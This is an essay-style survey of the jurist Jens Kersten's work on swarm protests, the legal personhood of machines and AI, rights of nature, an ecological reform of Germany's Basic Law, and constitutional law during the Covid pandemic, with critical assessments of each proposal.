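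Suppose 20,000 people write to a member of parliament overnight, demanding a vote against a trade agreement. The member has good reason to read at least some of the messages, since the writers may have found a flaw that the committee missed, and a parliament that notices such flaws has a better claim to speak for the public. But if the member had to obey, voters who had not written would have no say, and they could not vote the swarm out at the next election because it does not stand for office. Kersten had found that Hardt and Negri left this gap in representation and accountability.

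It is harder to tell an attack from a protest, since both may reach the member as the same flood of messages. Numbers alone are not enough to distinguish them, and the means people use seem a better guide. In 2012 Kersten had described how anonymous groups order hundreds of goods in a victim's name, and how such campaigns can endanger the victim's life. Such a campaign is plainly an attack, even if only a few people take part.

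LMU Munich lists six reviews of the book, one of them in a newsletter on policing. The publisher released it as an e-book in 2025 without revising the text. Since 2017, however, it has become easier for one person with suitable software to imitate a large crowd, so a state that wants to listen to swarms must first find out whether real people are taking part.

### Three constellations

In 2015 Kersten published "Menschen und Maschinen" ("Humans and Machines") in the *JuristenZeitung*, a leading German law journal. Its subtitle distinguishes instrumental, symbiotic and autonomous constellations. These are roughly cases where a person uses a machine as a tool, works so closely with it that their contributions are hard to separate, or faces a machine that acts independently. The distinction is useful to lawyers because the same device can appear in all three. A translation program, for example,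 may look up single words for a translator, draft a text that the translator rewrites, or answer a company's foreign customers without anyone reading the replies.

Kersten published the essay "Die maschinelle Person" ("The Machine Person") in 2016 and the article "Relative Rechtssubjektivität" ("Relative Legal Subjecthood") in 2017. The article's subtitle names both autonomous machines and emergent swarms, joining the two lines of his work. The word "relative" suggests a graded status, perhaps close to the partial legal capacity that an unborn child has as an heir.

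In *Unterwachen und Schlafen*, a 2018 review of a book on media studies, Kersten asks whether people should encounter machines as objects or as juristic persons, but he does not answer the question. The review is mostly about the problem that people may not know they are dealing with a machine, because assistance systems in homes, care and traffic increasingly work without a visible interface. Kersten concludes that the relationship between humans and machines needs renegotiating in law as well as in design.

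One example is a floor with sensors in an elderly woman's flat, which registers her movements and responds if she falls. She gives up some of her independence to the system so that she can go on living independently. Lawyers usually weigh one person's right against another's, but here the conflict lies within her own right of personality. Kersten suggests offering several versions of such systems so that users, rather than designers, deliberately choose how much protection they need. This works for users who understand the options, but it helps less for those with dementia, who make up many of the people for whom such floors are useful.

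He also accepts the book's warning that people give machines a human shape or voice in order to trust them, and then let the machines make decisions that people are unsure about themselves. For self-driving cars, he wants lawyers to work out where an interface has to reappear so that users keep their autonomy and responsibility. He would divide responsibility among developers, manufacturers, owners, users, the legislature and the traffic authorities, and does not include the car itself.

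### Artists, bots and basic rights

In 2019 and 2020 Kersten wrote about art made with artificial intelligence (AI). His doctoral student Amelie Rossipaul then wrote a dissertation on AI in communication and art, which the Munich faculty accepted in 2022. In the preface to *Künstliche Intelligenz in Kommunikation und Kunst*, Rossipaul (2023) thanks him for encouraging the openness that the subject required.

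Rossipaul uses the three constellations to ask who can claim the artistic freedom that the Basic Law guarantees. Her instrumental cases include AARON, a drawing program that the painter Harold Cohen developed over decades. She treats AARON as a tool, and the right belongs to the artist. The symbiotic cases include *I Am AI*, an album that the singer Taryn Southern composed with AI software. Rossipaul considers whether singer and software each have their own status, or whether they together form an association that could hold the right. The autonomous cases are Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that draws, and e-David, a painting machine. Here she treats the AI as the artist and the holder of the right.

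Rossipaul first has to show that a machine can hold rights at all. She considers partial legal capacity an appropriate intermediate solution and prefers it to full legal personhood for AI. For basic rights, she builds on Article 19 of the Basic Law, which extends them to domestic juristic persons as far as the nature of each right permits. The Federal Constitutional Court has often justified this extension by pointing to the humans behind a company. Rossipaul argues that the lack of such human backing does not rule AI out.

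Her most contentious conclusion is that a social bot can hold freedom of speech independently of the person who uses it. Social bots are programs that post on social media, often from accounts that look like real people's. She examines whether they should lose this protection because of false news or deception about identity.

It is not obvious what a separate right for the bot adds, because the person behind it already has freedom of speech and can go to court if the state deletes the posts. Such a right matters mainly when nobody stands behind a post in any meaningful sense, and then it is unclear whose interest it would serve. It could be defended on the ground that listeners benefit from a wide range of opinions, whatever their source, but a thousand bots that repeat one opinion do not widen the range, and they make it easier to mount the attacks on parliament that Kersten wants to prevent.

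### Teubner, Auer and the electronic person

Most German lawyers who discuss the legal status of machines are concerned with compensation, a subject of private law. In *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, Forster and Rieder (2021) describe autonomous agents as machines that can change their own rules of behaviour by learning. If such a machine injures someone in a way nobody could foresee, the manufacturer and the user may both have taken all reasonable care. Where liability depends on fault, the injured person then receives nothing, a problem lawyers call the responsibility gap.

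Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, wants to close gaps in liability by giving software agents partial legal capacity. His main article on this, *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), starts from the risks of such agents. They make their own decisions, and they work so closely with people that it can be impossible to say whose decision it was. Networks of programs add a further risk, because there may be no single program that caused the result. Under his proposal, a company would answer for its software's mistakes much as it does for its employees' mistakes, and for this purpose the law would have to recognise the software as something that can act. Teubner does not want machines to own property or vote.

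In a short statement on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, Teubner responds to the objection that software is not a person by arguing that it need not be one. He describes software agents as flows of information to which society attributes identity and the ability to act. He argues that society does the same with companies, and that this attribution is the basis of the juristic person.

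The legal theorist Marietta Auer (2019), in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, calls the idea a refreshing anachronism. She accuses Teubner of falsely humanising software, and considers partial legal capacity neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks he identifies.

Road traffic law supports her view that it is unnecessary. In Germany the keeper of a car generally has to pay for injuries it causes, even without fault, so a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car does not need to sue the car. Parliament could extend this strict liability to other machines. The comparison with companies also has a weakness, because a company can pay its debts from its own assets, while a program has none unless somebody provides them. Teubner's argument is stronger for contracts. When a purchasing program negotiates a price that no employee has seen, calling the result the employee's declaration is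 artificial, and recognising the program as a representative would describe what happened more accurately.

Kersten takes part in this debate but is not one of the main opponents in it. *Rechtstheoretische Konzeptionen von Rechtssubjektivität*, an outline for a doctoral thesis in Vienna, cites his 2017 article alongside Auer's. This shows that others consider the article part of the discussion, but not that it changed anyone's mind. His 2018 remarks on self-driving cars are compatible with either side, since Teubner would also keep people and companies liable.

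The European Parliament brought the idea into politics in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots. No such status exists in German law. Legislators have instead adjusted liability rules. For example, a 2024 European directive extends strict product liability to software.

The question remains open among lawyers. Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, examines the reasons for and against an electronic person, using literature up to July 2025. She considers the responsibility gap separately for contract formation, breach of contract and non-contractual injuries, and compares an electronic person with other remedies, such as applying the rules on employers or animal keepers by analogy. In her view, the legislature now confers legal personality, so the lack of a soul or a body does not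 settle the matter.

Hawighorst also complains of confused terminology. German doctrine recognises entities that have legal capacity without being persons, which she considers contradictory. She criticises partial legal capacity, the solution Rossipaul favours for AI, and asks whether the campaign for the rights of animals and nature could serve as a model for machines.

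## Ecology and constitutional theory, 2012 onwards

The chemist Paul Crutzen coined the term Anthropocene around 2000. Geologists normally define an age in retrospect, but this one is still under way, and the humans responsible for it can still change their behaviour. Kersten therefore thinks the term calls for a legal theory as well as a geological one. He contributed an essay on "the enjoyment of complexity" to Trischler's collection *Anthropocene* (2013) and published a longer study in 2014. In 2024 the international geologists' union voted against recognising the Anthropocene as a formal epoch, but this does little to weaken Kersten's argument, because the damage he bases it on doesn't depend on the term's formal status.

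### Contract, composition or conflict

In *Das Anthropozän-Konzept* (2014), Kersten compares three political interpretations of the Anthropocene. The first is a contract in which all of humanity agrees to manage the Earth. The climate researcher Hans Joachim Schellnhuber had laid the groundwork for this idea in 1999 by describing the Earth system as E = (N, H). N stands for the natural spheres, such as the atmosphere and the biosphere, and H for the human factor. H has two parts: A, which covers all human lives, actions and products, and S, a "global subject" that forms through worldwide communication and regulates the system from inside. Schellnhuber called S a modern Leviathan and expected it to govern by a kind of online democracy. In 2011, a German government advisory council he chaired proposed a world social contract for sustainability, with a new UN council equal in rank to the Security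 Council.

Kersten doubts that a world so divided in culture, religion and wealth can share one social contract, even as a metaphor. Hobbes could rely on his readers' fear of their neighbours, but few people feel similarly threatened by the loss of a species. Kersten also considers sustainability too weak as a guiding principle. It balances social, economic and ecological interests, so decision-makers can always override the ecological ones if they feign enough regret. It is also no help once the damage is irreversible, as when a species has died out.

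The second reading, composition, comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who denies that there is one given nature for scientists to discover. Humans partly caused the ozone hole, for example, and it in turn influences what they do. Latour wants to assemble such networks of people and things slowly and cautiously. He imagines a parliament whose upper house decides who and what belongs to the community and whose lower house deals with conflicts among the members. Kersten finds this highly original but lacking in criteria, because Latour describes how to proceed but hardly ever what to aim for. Latour also hopes that people will take responsibility once the consequences of their acts come back to them, but often they do not, as when a household's rubbish ends up on another continent.

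Kersten prefers the third reading, conflict. He wants to keep the distinction between nature and culture, because he fears that people will find it easier to consume a nature they regard as part of their own culture. Conflicts between economy and ecology should be fairer, harder and more open than a search for harmony allows. He distinguishes three types, according to what is at stake for an ecosystem:

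- Resistance is at issue when an intervention threatens to destroy the ecosystem's functions altogether. The state may then have to forbid it.
- Resilience is at issue when the ecosystem could adapt. The solution can be experimental and can change over time.
- Persistence means preserving a particular state for the long term, such as a landscape with rare species. This may require people to intervene against natural change, and here Kersten still finds sustainability useful as a standard.

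Kersten wants to admit animals, natural goods and landscapes as parties to a conflict, alongside people. This works best inside a state with functioning courts. The conflict model lacks a world court to settle global disputes, such as one between an island being submerged by rising seas and all the world's emitters, just as the contract model lacks a world government.

### From object to person

In 2014 Kersten thought that German law already went some way towards recognising nature's rights. Several state constitutions, including Bavaria's, require respect for animals as living beings or fellow creatures. He argued that the law normally respects someone by recognising their legal status, and that these animals therefore already have rights. Under the Basic Law, parliament could grant such rights by ordinary statute. Rupert Scholz took the opposite view in a leading commentary on the Basic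 Law. Kersten's argument depends heavily on the word "respect", and it is doubtful that Bavaria's drafters expected animals to bring court cases.

*Who Needs Rights of Nature?* (Kersten 2017) sets out five ways in which law can deal with nature. Law can protect nature indirectly, for instance when people sue because pollution has damaged their health. International law can treat parts of nature as the common heritage of humanity, or more weakly as its common concern, as the 1992 convention on biodiversity does. A constitution can oblige the state to protect nature, as Germany's does, or give people a right to a favourable environment, as Russia's did in 1993. Finally, nature can itself be a legal person. Ecuador adopted this solution in 2008, and anyone there may call on the authorities to enforce the rights of nature, or Pachamama (Mother Earth).

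Kersten considers Ecuador's approach the most inspiring. He points out that the law has long accepted companies and trusts, which are accumulations of money, as persons. He writes that lawyers "travel with very light luggage" when they use the concept and need not settle what Aristotle or Kant meant by a person. In his view, the real resistance comes from the economic interests of those who want to use or pollute nature.

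In LMU's *On the fundamental rights of foxes* (2023), a portrait in the university's research magazine, Kersten says that human dignity should remain reserved for humans because of the Holocaust and the Second World War. That is a good moral reason, but it means that lawyers do sometimes rely on moral commitments when deciding who should have rights. An opponent who wants to reserve other basic rights for humans may have moral reasons too.

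His 2020 article "Natur als Rechtssubjekt" ("Nature as a Legal Subject") brought the idea to a wider public. It appeared in *Natur- und Artenschutz*, an issue of APuZ, a magazine published by Germany's federal agency for civic education. Kersten used the subtitle to call for an ecological revolution of the law.

### An ecological Basic Law

Kersten made the case for an ecological revolution in his book *Das ökologische Grundgesetz* ("The Ecological Basic Law", 2022) and summarised it in an essay for the political monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* (2022). In his account, the eighteenth-century revolutions produced the liberal constitution, and the Weimar constitution of 1919 added the welfare state. He argues that both allowed rich countries to prosper at the expense of nature and the global South, so a third, ecological revolution has to follow.

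Kersten mainly criticises Article 20a, the Basic Law's environmental clause, which dates from 1994 and has included animals since 2002. He objects that it recognises only one actor, the state, which has wide discretion over whether, when and how to act. Neither citizens nor nature can sue under it. He also notes that the article mentions the constitutional order, legislation, law and justice in one sentence, and calls this an "Angstklausel", a clause written out of fear that protection might go too far.

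The Federal Constitutional Court gave Article 20a more weight in March 2021, in a case brought mainly by young people against the Climate Protection Act. The Act had postponed much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court held that this could later require drastic restrictions of people's freedom and that parliament had to spread the burden more fairly over time. Kersten sums up the reasoning as an equation in which a right to freedom plus Article 20a yields a right to "intertemporal" freedom. Within months parliament raised its 2030 emissions target from 55 to 65 per cent below 1990 levels.

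Kersten would extend this reasoning to a share in biodiversity, and also to equality, because the present generation is using up ores and fossil fuels. But he thinks a single judgment does not make an ecological constitution. The decision weakens his claim that Article 20a had played no constitutional role in almost thirty years, because the article is half of his equation.

Kersten (2023), in *Ecological Constitutionalism*, presents the programme in English as a model for all the states of the global North. It covers every part of a constitution:

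- **Preamble.** The constitution would declare responsibility for the health of the planet, on a par with freedom, prosperity and peace.
- **New basic rights.** Citizens would have a right to ecological integrity, meaning an intact environment, and a right to ecological information. To fulfil the second, parliament could make companies report on how sustainable they are.
- **Limits on freedoms.** Parliament could restrict freedom of action for the sake of the "ecological common good", which it would itself define and keep under review. The Basic Law already states that property entails obligations. Kersten would add that owners owe them to the social and ecological good of the public.
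- **Rights of nature.** Article 19, which extends basic rights to companies, would also cover "ecological persons".
- **State principle.** Article 20 would define Germany as a democratic, social and ecological federal state.
- **State aims.** These would include biodiversity, the oceans and the climate, as well as environmental justice, the fair distribution of environmental burdens. This concerns the family living beside a motorway, and also what rich countries owe to poor ones.
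- **State organs.** The Bundestag would hold an ecological budget debate every year and appoint a commissioner for nature. The environment minister could object to government decisions, and the head of state would set up a council for sustainable development.

Part of the programme already exists in the constitutions of Brandenburg, Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt, which make property subject to the protection of natural resources. The idea came from the East German civil rights movement. Kersten regrets that the reformers of the Basic Law ignored the movement's proposals after reunification and settled for Article 20a.

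Kersten's most questionable proposal is to give half the voting seats on the Bundestag's environment committee to volunteers. Conservation groups and the national academy of sciences would nominate them, and the federal president would appoint them. Kersten wants to bring expertise into parliament, but nobody could vote these members out, and in his work on swarms he had defended elected members of parliament against pressure from people who answer to no voter. Non-voting advisers would provide the same expertise.

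Amending the Basic Law takes two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. So parties that reject the programme can block its amendments with a little over a third of the votes in either chamber. But parts of the programme need no amendment. Article 14 already lets parliament define the content of property by ordinary law, and the Bundestag could hold an ecological budget debate next year.

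### A river goes to court

Suppose an authority permits a chemical plant on the Elbe to discharge more waste water, and the fish begin to die. Under present law, a fisherman downstream can sue if the discharge violates his own rights, and a recognised conservation association can challenge many such permits. A citizen who just cares about the river generally cannot sue. The campaign network Netzwerk Rechte der Natur explains that German law does not in principle provide for lawsuits on behalf of the public and does not recognise nature as a holder of basic rights.

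Under Kersten's proposal, the Elbe could be an ecological person with a right to integrity. Parliament would decide whether a single guardian, an association or anyone at all could represent it. In the LMU portrait, Kersten is open to letting anyone represent large ecosystems, so that a person on the other side of the world could sue on behalf of the Elbe or the Rhine.

The river would first sue the authority that issued the permit, because basic rights in Germany primarily bind the state. To claim damages from the company, the river would also need rules in ordinary law. Kersten envisages an ecological code for this, alongside the existing civil and social codes.

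The court would then have to weigh the river's integrity against the company's property and freedom to do business. Kersten insists that nature would not always win. He holds that property deserves more protection the more it rests on the owner's achievement. On this view, the company has a strong claim to the plant it built but a weak claim to use the river as a drain, particularly since German law already does not allow anyone to own flowing water.

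His three types of conflict from 2014 suggest how the case might end. If the discharge would kill the river's ecosystem and no filter could prevent this, the court could strike down the permit. If the river could recover, stricter limits and regular measurements might be enough. If the discharge were harmless to the river as a whole but threatened a rare mussel on one stretch, the court might order the company to move the outlet.

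Germany's administrative courts already make comparable judgments when an association sues. The main difference is that the river's interest would rank as a basic right, which parliament could not remove by amending an ordinary environmental statute.

### Objections

The simplest objection is that existing law is sufficient if the authorities apply it. Conservation groups can already go to court, as noted in the LMU portrait. Kersten replies that they do so too rarely to deal with all environmental problems, and that in a liberal society only those who can sue get a hearing in politics. This is a good reason to make lawsuits easier, but parliament could do that by giving associations more money and wider rights to sue, without making the Elbe a legal person.

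In 1978 the environmental lawyer Michael Kloepfer argued against a basic right to environmental protection, and most German lawyers still reject one. Kersten answers that such rights already exist in the states. Brandenburg protects people from unreasonable dangers caused by changes to their natural surroundings, and Bavaria guarantees the enjoyment of nature. In the 1980s Klaus Bosselmann went further and demanded the "legal emancipation" of nature. *Vom Regen in die Traufe* ("out of the frying pan into the fire") criticised this demand in reply.

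In *Disrobing Rights*, Tabios Hillebrecht raises the problem that only humans can enforce nature's rights or rule on them. She also doubts that people will respect these rights when nature threatens their own safety. For example, few judges would defend a flooding river's freedom of movement against a town that wants a dyke.

Kersten can reply that companies also speak only through human beings, but a river, unlike a company's shareholders, cannot dismiss a representative who acts against its interests. The difficulty increases if anyone may sue. One group might ask for a hydroelectric dam on behalf of the climate, which Kersten would also allow parliament to recognise as a legal person, while another opposed the dam on behalf of the river. The judge would then have to decide between two human opinions about what nature needs.

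The third objection concerns democracy. Bookman (2024), in *Demystifying Environmental Constitutionalism*, warns that entrenching environmental rights and relying on courts to enforce them comes at the expense of democratic participation. He calls one type of environmental constitutionalism transformative because it seeks to change social, political and economic systems together, and Kersten's programme plainly fits this description.

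Kersten partly answers Bookman's worry. Parliament would decide which parts of nature become legal persons, who represents them and what the ecological common good requires, and half of his programme concerns parliament and government. But he also wants lawsuits to drive the law forward, and describes this as the heart of ecological constitutionalism. Judges would decide more as more of these lawsuits succeeded, and only a two-thirds majority could correct them on a point of constitutional law, so the worry still seems justified.

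Kersten suggests that foxes could have a right to life, physical integrity and freedom of movement. He does not want to ban mowing the lawn or picking daisies, and would protect common plants only as part of their habitat. But a right to life for individual animals would be hard to limit to foxes, since a pig facing slaughter has more at stake than a fox in a national park. Parliament could exclude farm animals, but the price of meat would not be a good enough reason.

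### German courts since 2024

In August 2024 the regional court in Erfurt became the first German court to rely on rights of nature. The case concerned a diesel car with an illegal device that weakened its emission controls. The court derived rights of nature from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and held that they strengthened the buyer's claim for damages. It used the same argument in a second diesel case that October. Nature was not a party to either case, and the damages went to the car's buyer. The judgments do not bind other courts.

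The Bundestag has not adopted Kersten's amendment. His influence is easier to see among campaigners. In the environmental journal *politische ökologie* (2025), advocates cite him for the view that new holders of rights have historically been an answer to deep political and social crises. They also claim that the rights of nature reverse the burden of proof, so that nature can act before harm occurs. Kersten's model does not go that far, because a right that a court must weigh against property does not by itself determine who bears the burden of proof. He returned to the subject with an article on governance for APuZ's *Anthropozän* (2025).

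### Bringing the constitution to a point

In *Die Notwendigkeit der Zuspitzung* (2020), roughly "the necessity of bringing things to a point", Kersten explains the method behind such proposals. He regards the Basic Law as an assemblage of differing rules that does not follow from one principle and therefore needs pointed interpretation.

The Basic Law's text gives Kersten some support, since it combines articles on religion from the Weimar constitution, emergency rules from 1968 and the environmental clause from 1994, each reflecting the compromises of its time. An interpreter who tries to reconcile everything may end up saying very little, whereas a pointed thesis can be wrong, so others know what to argue against. But the interpreter may also find in the assemblage whatever he wants to sharpen. Kersten's 2014 argument about the word "respect" is open to this criticism, but his proposal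 for ecological persons is not, because he openly asks for a constitutional amendment.

In *Der Verfassungsstaat in der Corona-Krise*, which went through three editions between 2020 and 2022, Kersten and the public lawyer Stephan Rixen argue that the pandemic was not a state of exception. The term is associated with the legal theorist Carl Schmitt, for whom the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, when the state suspends the law to save itself. Many people thought something like this had happened in the spring of 2020, when schools were closed and police officers were checking park benches.

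The text of the Basic Law supports Kersten and Rixen. Its emergency rules cover war, disasters and threats to the democratic order, but they contain no general power to suspend basic rights. The Basic Law lists epidemics separately, among the ordinary grounds for restricting freedom of movement and the privacy of the home. The courts also stayed open. In April 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ordered the city of Giessen to reconsider its ban on a protest against the restrictions, because the city had wrongly assumed it had no choice. In November 2021 the court upheld night-time curfews and limits on social contact after examining whether they were proportionate.

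This shows that the constitution remained in force, but not how much it restrained the governments. They relied for months on a broadly worded clause in the Infection Protection Act, until parliament added a detailed list of permitted measures in November 2020. A critic could accept that there was no state of exception in law and still say that life under the restrictions felt much like one. The thesis is most useful as a standard for judging the governments, because Kersten and Rixen require them to justify every restriction, including the closure of playgrounds, and do not let them use an exception as an excuse.
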